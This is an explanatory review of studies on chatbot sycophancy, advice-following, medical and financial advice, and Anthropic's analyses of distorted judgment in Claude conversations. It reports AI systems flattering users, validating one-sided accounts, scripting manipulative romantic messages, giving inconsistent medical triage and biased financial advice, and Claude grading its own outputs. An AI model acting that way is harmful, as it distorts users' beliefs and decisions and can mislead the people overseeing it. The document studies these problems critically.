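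Folk and Dunn found a link in both directions, but only on one of two measures. When people felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single survey question, they tended to use chatbots more four months later. When they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but more use did not predict a loss of connection. Dunn's explanation is that a person's general sense of connection changes slowly, whereas a feeling of isolation can shift within months. The link from use to isolation may also be a chance result. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

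Even if someone starts using a chatbot before they feel isolated, the chatbot may not be the cause. A man whose closest friend is gradually drifting away might start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, even though he would have felt isolated anyway. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events, and found that these did not lead to more chatbot use. That makes a sudden upheaval a less likely explanation, but a list of events would not include a fading friendship.

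*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Character.AI users, has the same difficulty. The researchers questioned 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured all three in the same survey, so unhappiness could equally have led people to withdraw from others and talk to chatbots. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use.

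The estimated effect was also tiny. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use was about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people, and a fall of one standard deviation in that time went with a fall of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

Some users may feel cared for and lonely at once. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) surveyed 467 people who talked to AI socially. Those with closer bonds to their chatbot felt much more cared for in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to how lonely they were in general.

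A more direct test would recruit people who already use chatbots heavily for company and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down for two months. If the chatbots were making them lonely, that half should end up less lonely than the rest. If the chatbots gave them comfort they could not get elsewhere, that half should end up lonelier.

### Small averages and serious harm

The average effects in these trials are mostly small or undetectable, but some of the users drawn into delusional spirals lost weeks of their lives or worse. Both findings can be true because an average does not show how an effect is distributed. The difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction could mean that everyone who used the sycophantic chatbot was 0.19 points less satisfied, or that one person in ten was 1.9 points less satisfied and the rest were unaffected.

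Researchers can look for such a group by checking whether an effect is larger among people who seem vulnerable. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had a larger effect on people who had weaker social networks, were more agreeable or trusted AI advice more. Guingrich and Graziano sorted their Replika users by loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar traits, and the 31 more vulnerable users reported no greater effect on their relationships than the other 47. With so few people, the researchers could have detected only a large difference.

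Other researchers did find a difference, but they did not assign anyone to use a chatbot. People with small social networks who looked to AI companions for emotional support had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The results may differ because of who took part. The volunteers in the two trials agreed to regular sessions for a modest payment, while the most isolated users of companion apps may talk to their chatbots for hours and would be hard to recruit.

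A trial can miss very rare harms. Suppose that three weeks with a flattering chatbot caused a serious crisis in one user in 1,000. A group of 340 people, about the size of each group in Ibrahim's trial, would have a 71% chance of including no such case, and a single case would look like a coincidence. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean a million crises. To detect harm that rare, researchers need records of far more conversations than a trial can collect.

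## The British trial: people follow the advice, and what it does for them

Bad advice from a chatbot does harm mainly when people act on it. The experiments on quarrels and emotional support leave open how often they do, because they mostly measured opinions and feelings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial to find out (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% of them answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

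Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, which had different instructions for each group. The instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the participant's personal details and survey answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies or interests.

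Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The share was lower for every separate topic, ranging from 64.8% for careers to 73.0% for health, so the researchers must have counted a different set of participants for those figures.

Most participants still followed the advice when more was at stake. A language model rated the main advice in each conversation by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and more than 60% of participants said they had followed advice rated high or very high. Among people with very severe problems, 62% did. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely on a chatbot less when a mistake would have worse consequences. However, the estimated effect of higher stakes was negative and only just missed the researchers' threshold, so the data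 are also compatible with a modest drop.

### What a report of compliance can show

Participants reported their own behaviour to the researchers who had paid them to take part. Some may have said they followed the advice to please the researchers, and others may have misremembered. A woman who had already decided to ask for a raise could truthfully say she followed the chatbot's advice to speak to her manager, even though the advice changed nothing. Participants may also have counted a first step as following the advice, such as opening a job site when advised to change careers, which few people do within three weeks.

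The hobby group had the same reasons to exaggerate, so the gap of 16 percentage points is better evidence of influence than the 75.6%. But the chatbot gave much more advice in the personal conversations, which could explain part of the gap. Suppose people follow any single suggestion 26% of the time and say they followed the advice if they acted on at least one. With three suggestions, 59% would say they followed it, and with five, 78% would, even if they found personal advice no more persuasive than hobby advice.

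Giving the chatbot a participant's details raised reported compliance from 73.6% to 77.7%. This result does not have the same problem, because the amount of advice hardly changed. Instructions about safety or concrete steps made no clear difference to reported compliance.

People were also more likely to follow advice in conversations where the chatbot flattered them more or seemed to seek their approval. Luettgau and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis, and they found no such link with their overall sycophancy score. People who are keen to change may both draw more praise from the chatbot and act on more advice.

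In a stronger trial, researchers would ask people before the chat what they planned to do, then check for actions that leave a record, such as a doctor's appointment or a job application.

### Little harmful advice and no lasting benefit

To protect participants, the researchers had a small language model check every reply before it appeared. They had trained the model on thousands of examples of advice that clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors had rated from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). When the model flagged a reply, the software generated a new one.

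The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Instructing GPT-4o to be careful did not measurably lower the rate.

The true rate may be higher, because the team reviewed only the messages that the grader flagged. The grader was 96% accurate at telling safe examples from clearly harmful ones, but that test left out borderline cases. The human experts often disagreed with one another.

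The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being, which is unsurprising after 20 minutes spent thinking about it. Two to three weeks later the difference had gone. People with a personalised adviser scored slightly higher on well-being than those with an impersonal one, but no higher than the hobby group. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, possibly because motivated people are more likely both to act and to feel better.

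The researchers also looked for individuals who had got worse. About 6% to 8% of people in each group scored noticeably worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires, whether they had talked about a problem or a hobby.

These results are evidence against large effects, good or bad, from a single conversation, but they do not show that the advice was useless. Someone who books a dental appointment may have taken good advice without becoming happier within three weeks. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

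### Five days with a chatbot that knows the user

The British trial tested personalisation in one conversation, whereas commercial chatbots can build up information about a user over months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot received a profile drawn from a long survey about the user's life and personality. The third group's chatbot had no personal information.

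Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not make them feel closer to it or more regretful about sharing information. In a separate task, the chatbot proposed new uses for a household object, some impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the third group. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ideas (d = 0.17), and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster from day to day. The researchers did not correct these two results for the many outcomes they tested, so either could be due to chance.

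After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing than the impersonal group to take the advice (d of about 0.35 and 0.41), though the gap had narrowed by the end. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it already has information about them. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, and differed from the impersonal version only in its instructions to tailor its replies. Clumsy attempts at tailoring may therefore be a better explanation.

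By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. People who used the impersonal chatbot or the one with a memory had become less comfortable asking humans for advice, while those whose chatbot had the survey profile were as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study cannot show that the chatbots caused the decline, although it resembles the growing preference for chatbots in the longer trials of emotional support.

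### Thirty decisions and a sycophantic adviser

If people follow a chatbot's advice and the chatbot tends to agree with them, it might push them further the way they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on 1,510 American adults. The two economists used 30 decisions from other researchers' studies, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much to save, how to estimate a tax bill and whether to support a policy. Most of the decisions involved real money.

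Each participant made ten of the decisions. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of the chatbot had instructions meant to imitate an ordinary consumer chatbot. The other had the same instructions plus a line telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

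The researchers measured sycophancy by having a language model list the arguments that the chatbot raised in each conversation. The share of arguments supporting the user's leaning was 62% with the ordinary version and 77% with the more sycophantic one. Both versions also agreed with users and flattered them more often than they disagreed or criticised.

The ordinary chatbot nevertheless brought people's choices closer together. Without a chat, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. If generous people would have given the stranger $2 on average without a chat, and less generous people $1, a reduction of a fifth would bring them to about $1.90 and $1.10. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

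This surprised most specialists. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people apart.

The most likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still supply new information. Someone inclined to keep the $3 might hear five arguments for keeping it and three against. If she had thought of only one of those three, she may give a little more. People who know that chatbots flatter can also give less weight to a chatbot's agreement. In line with both ideas, people's answers became more accurate on questions with a correct answer (by 0.12 standard deviations), and regular AI users moved towards the middle more than occasional users did. However, participants also became more confident in choices that nobody could check, and moving towards the middle is not an improvement if one side was right.

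The results are good evidence that ordinary sycophancy does not make people more extreme in every kind of decision, but they are weaker evidence about quarrels. A participant dividing $3 with a stranger has no history with him and no pride to defend, and the chatbot has as much information about the rules of the game as she does. Someone complaining about her sister controls nearly all the information the chatbot gets. Conlon and Schwardmann note that flattery may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity. The Stanford experiments cannot settle this because they had no group without a chatbot.

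The two studies also differ on what users like. The Stanford participants preferred flattery to criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings can both be true if people like a moderate amount of agreement and the ordinary chatbot already provides it. Companies would then have little reason to increase or reduce the flattery.

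### A man who replaced his salt with bromide

The effect of following a chatbot's advice depends on how good the advice is. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes one of the best-known bad outcomes. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

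He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many sedatives contained bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He left hospital after three weeks and was still well two weeks later without medication.

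The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can say exactly what ChatGPT told him, whether it warned him, or whether he mentioned food or asked further questions. They could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but according to the report, this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

The doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, asking what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, though it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him. The answer might have been reasonable for a chemist, but a doctor who heard the question from a patient would probably have asked what he planned to do with the bromide.

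OpenAI referred a reporter to its terms of service, which state that its products are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the company also said it was training its products to encourage users to seek professional advice. That encouragement might have helped this man, but only if ChatGPT had treated his chemistry question as a question about his diet.

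### Good answers that did not reach the patient

Missing context also caused problems in a much larger study. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be the cause and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

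The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of the last group was a search engine or their own knowledge. They also gave each model the full written scenarios without a human user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one when talking with a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
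|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition, with the comparison group's odds of naming one 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the comparison group would have done so in about 47%.

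Communication seems to have failed in two ways. First, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone but in only about 69% of conversations with users, partly because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more. Second, even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking out the correct ones.

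The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real people would have missed most of this. The models usually passed when given medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did in each scenario did not predict how well real people would do. Many tests of sycophancy and delusion also rely on simulated users, so they may be poor predictors too.

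University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls this the largest user study of language models that help the public with medical decisions. But the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, although Bean and colleagues caution that higher exam scores do not necessarily help real users. The participants were also paid £2.25 to role-play. Someone with an agonising headache would probably describe it more fully than someone who has just read about one, but might also be too frightened to weigh up a list of possible causes.

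### Advice that compared well

Chatbots do better when a single message contains most of what an adviser needs to know. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personal trainers, counsellors and human resources staff. Each person read two of the posts, with four replies to each, without knowing who had written the replies. These were the most popular human comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

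The raters ranked both models above both human comments, and by a wider margin when judging which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on most qualities, including warmth and likely effectiveness, but raters thought it was somewhat more sycophantic. They often recognised the models' replies as AI-written but still preferred them.

Length may explain part of the preference. For 25 of the posts, the top human comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191. In a second experiment, a language model edited the human comments. Raters ranked the edited comments best overall when the model expanded them to an average of 317 words, and last when it followed the professionals' suggestions and kept them to about 120 words. The extra words may have added useful detail or only made the comments look more thorough. The raters judged how effective the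 advice seemed, but nobody tried it. The study also did not assess safety, and the team had removed posts about crises and self-harm.

These results are consistent with the Stanford finding that models side with users far more than Reddit commenters do. A man who asks how to stop wasting his evenings has already admitted a fault and wants help correcting it, so agreeing with him does less harm than it would if he were asking about a quarrel.

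Financial advice is easier to assess because researchers can calculate its consequences. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes a study by Taha Choukhmane of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three colleagues. The researchers had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and put these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated people who followed the answers from age 22 to 89, with realistic changes in income, employment and taxes.

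The chatbots told people to save while working, put much of their money into diversified stock funds and reduce their stock holdings after 45. Almost everyone over 30 who followed this advice would build up a sizeable reserve. The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. The chatbots told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings. They also rarely told people to rebalance, which means buying and selling to restore the intended mix of investments after prices move.

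The simulated people followed all of the chatbot's advice for decades. In the British trial, about a quarter of participants said they had not followed the advice they got in a single conversation, so real savers would probably gain less than the simulated ones.

The advice also varied with the person asking. Following the answers to women's requests would leave a saver with about $50,000 less at age 60 than following the answers to men's. About two-thirds of the difference came from how women and men wrote their requests. The rest appeared when the researchers labelled the same request as a woman's instead of a man's. People who had never asked AI for financial advice got answers that would leave them almost $100,000 worse off than experienced users.

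Chatbots gave better advice when people stated their age, income, savings and job security, but few did. One participant asked only where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. A human adviser would ask that person about debts and emergency savings before recommending a fund, and a chatbot could do the same.

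## What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

Trials are too small to detect rare harms, but chatbot companies have records of millions of conversations that people started for their own reasons. In 2026 Anthropic published two analyses of conversations with Claude, one of how often Claude risked distorting people's judgment and one of how often it flattered people who wanted personal guidance. To protect privacy, Claude models read and sorted the conversations, and the researchers worked mostly from totals and summaries.

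### What people asked, and how often Claude flattered them

The later analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), began with a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000. A classifier picked out conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the world, and left out requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified.

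Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The rest concerned law, parenting, ethics, spirituality and personal development. Some people asked about serious matters, including medication doses, infant care and immigration. Some said they were asking Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources.

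Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each conversation for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

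These rates can't be compared with the far higher endorsement rates in the Stanford experiments. Anthropic used its grader to detect excessive agreement, whereas the endorsement rate includes every explicit approval, deserved or not.

Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations, although spirituality had a higher rate. The published percentages work out to about 1,100 sycophantic conversations about relationships, a third of the total, while the topic made up an eighth of the sample.

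Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks staying neutral is harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic when a user objects and has given only one side of the story.

But more frequent pushback explains little of the higher rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. If six more conversations in every 100 contain pushback, and pushback raises the rate by nine percentage points, the overall rate rises by only about half a point. The rate for relationships was 16 points above the average. Either pushback has a much stronger effect when people are discussing a partner, or most of the excess comes from something else, such as Claude hearing only one side of the story. Part of the link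 between pushback and sycophancy may also come from how sycophancy is defined, because it includes giving up a position under challenge, which can only happen when somebody challenges Claude.

### Training Claude to hold its position

Anthropic used these findings in training two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce flattery, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. For each conversation, the model in training wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

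To test the results, the researchers took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these with Anthropic by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers gave each new model part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, then graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said.

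Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. This result comes from conversations that had already gone wrong, so it does not mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%.

Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement. Many things change between one model and the next, and the company did not report training a version of Opus 4.7 without the artificial conversations for comparison. Sycophancy also fell in the other kinds of guidance, though the artificial conversations were all about relationships. The training's effect may have carried over to other subjects, or some other change may have reduced sycophancy in all of them.

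In one test conversation, a user wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer. Mythos Preview declined, saying it did not have enough information. That was the better answer because a writing sample is weak evidence of its author's intelligence, though such a writer still needs an honest opinion of the writing.

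In another conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

### Beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined a wider set of risks in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, had also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five chatbots. The team measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They measured risk rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or did afterwards.

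A woman having trouble with her partner might ask Claude whether he is manipulating her. If Claude says yes based on her account alone, her beliefs may become less accurate, which the researchers call reality distortion. In value-judgment distortion, she lets Claude decide what is right or what should matter to her, for example that protecting herself matters more than talking to him. In action distortion, she also lets Claude decide what she does, perhaps by asking it to write an angry message and sending it unchanged.

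The clearest examples of action distortion were scripted romantic messages. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote messages for users to send to people they were attracted to, often across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It chose the wording and emojis and told users when to send each message ("wait 3-4 hours"). It also suggested manipulative tactics and steps towards physical intimacy. Users sent the messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one. The recipients could also be misled, because they would be getting to know the user through words Claude had written.

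A small Claude model first discarded conversations with no bearing on these risks, such as most technical work, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe case of reality distortion might be confirming a delusion about a government plot. For value judgments and actions, "severe" meant the user systematically handed over moral judgment or left many decisions to Claude.

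Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the research. The table's last column applies them to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure that Sharma and colleagues consider conservative for the largest services.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Severe cases per day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 76,000 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
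| Action | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

These daily numbers are based on the assumption that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between companies. Milder cases of each kind of distortion were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

The averages also don't show how much the risk depends on the subject. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moderate or severe potential was very rare. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8% according to the paper, or 9.5% according to the chart in Anthropic's summary.

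Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with them, which the researchers call sycophantic validation. The next most common mechanism was false precision, such as predicting how many days an ex-partner would take to get in touch. Outright fabrication was rare. Claude's false or overconfident claims were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which it had no way to check.

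Some users appeared to act on what Claude had told them. About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, often followed by some action, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Several users who had sent Claude's messages to partners, former partners or relatives regretted it immediately, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

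### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. A company that rewarded its model for such ratings, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, could make these conversations more common. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts, often with regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average.

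The researchers also tested whether a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training would reward the same behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it from Claude and collected 32 replies to each. The preference model, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, selected replies that were about as likely to support disempowerment as those it rejected. On this test, it neither encouraged the problem, as raw ratings might, nor discouraged it.

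The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the increase. But the rise continued over several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have appeared at once. Conversations about sensitive subjects also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate increased within those subjects too.

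A change in which users rate their conversations could produce such a trend even if conversations had not become riskier. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation in one month, of whom 50 had a risky conversation and 400 complain about technical mistakes. If better models prevent 300 of those complaints, the same 50 risky conversations make up 7.1% of the remaining 700 ratings instead of 5% of 1,000. Sharma and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations and do not choose between them, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude was getting worse.

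### Claude as the judge of Claude

Both analyses depend on Claude models grading Claude's conversations. For the January study, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of Opus 4.5. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random guesses on a four-level scale would come within one level about 63% of the time if all the levels were equally common.

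Such a small check is also weak evidence about rare events. The 1 in 1,300 rate for severe reality distortion amounts to about 1,100 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations that passed, its mistakes would make up about half of the total, and a test on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. The first screening also missed some cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

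Other researchers have found Claude a fairly consistent judge of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how much a chatbot agreed with and flattered people, and its ratings correlated highly with those of human assistants. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini scored 5,000 replies for sycophancy, and their scores correlated at 0.95. But among replies meant to avoid sycophancy, Claude's average score was about three times GPT-4o-mini's (0.146 against 0.046). A comparison between two models is therefore safer than a figure such as 9%, which a different judge might put noticeably higher or lower.

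Neither comparison rules out that Claude is especially lenient when grading Claude. Anthropic also used Claude to grade replies both in training and in the test afterwards, and OpenAI's sycophancy scores for GPT-5 have the same weakness. Staff checked a small number of the April grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. A larger check by outside readers would be more convincing.

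The summaries that Claude writes about groups of conversations probably make problems sound worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they tend to "assume the worst" and may describe simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The company advises researchers not to use them to estimate how common a problem is. The description of the romantic messages is one of these summaries, and the finding that validation was more common than fabrication was based on them. The January study's rates of severe cases are not affected, because they come from separate ratings of each conversation.

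### A company studying its own product

Anthropic has a stake in these results because it sells Claude, and it chose what to measure and publish. It published some unflattering findings, such as the 25% rate for relationships and the users who regretted sending Claude's messages, and it released the January study's grading instructions so that others could use them. But outsiders cannot repeat the count because they cannot read the conversations.

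Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received only grouped results and could not see the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no say in the conclusions.

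The three teams studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None set out to recheck the sycophancy rates, but the Oxford team's early results are relevant to the April study because they show that users pushed back more in conversations where Claude disagreed or refused. If disagreement prompts pushback and pushback is followed by flattery, a model that disagrees with users also has to avoid flattering them when they object. Another outside team could use the same arrangement to measure sycophancy with a judge from a different company.

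### What transcripts miss, and when deferring is reasonable

A transcript doesn't record what happens after the user stops typing. For example, a man who sends a message Claude wrote and loses a friend may never return to the conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their counts of people who acted on distorted advice as lower bounds, though false alarms by the grader could inflate them. Transcripts also can't show what someone would have done without Claude.

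People may also have good reasons to let Claude decide. A man who finds it hard to express himself might send an apology written by Claude because it expresses his feelings better than he could. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not harmful in itself, and note that patients often defer to doctors. In their view, it becomes harmful when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values. They acknowledge that the higher ratings for risky conversations may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer.

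Anthropic's two studies set standards that can conflict. In the April study, Claude was supposed to speak frankly, whatever the user wanted to hear. The grading instructions in the January study included an example in which a user asked whether it was wrong to have stopped replying to someone after three dates. Claude's answer that this was "disrespectful and immature" counted as mild value-judgment distortion, though it criticized the user rather than flattering them. A developer could lower a model's sycophancy score by training it to give firm verdicts, and lower its distortion score by training it to turn every moral question back to the user.

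A good adviser can often do both by saying what looks wrong in the user's account, what would change the adviser's mind, and that the decision is the user's. But the difference can be only a few words. In the preference-model test, the grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI published the closest equivalent for ChatGPT, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, in October 2025. The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

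False alarms could inflate these estimates, just as they could inflate Anthropic's rates of severe cases. OpenAI acknowledges this and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

We can't use the two companies' figures to rank their chatbots. Anthropic found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, but it used a different definition from OpenAI's and counted conversations instead of people. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and one shows strong attachment, OpenAI's method counts one affected person, while Anthropic's counts one conversation out of 20.

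OpenAI's estimates also describe the state of users, not the quality of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI reported that a recent update had reduced the number of replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%, but it did not say how many still did, so there is no ChatGPT figure to compare with Claude's 25% on relationships. Google, Meta, xAI and the makers of companion apps do not appear to have published comparable rates from real conversations.

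### Sycophancy in later Claude models

Anthropic's system cards for its newer models report sycophancy mainly by comparing one model with another. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but also reported slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It makes sense to report both, because a model that discouraged every plan would do well on a test of flattery alone.

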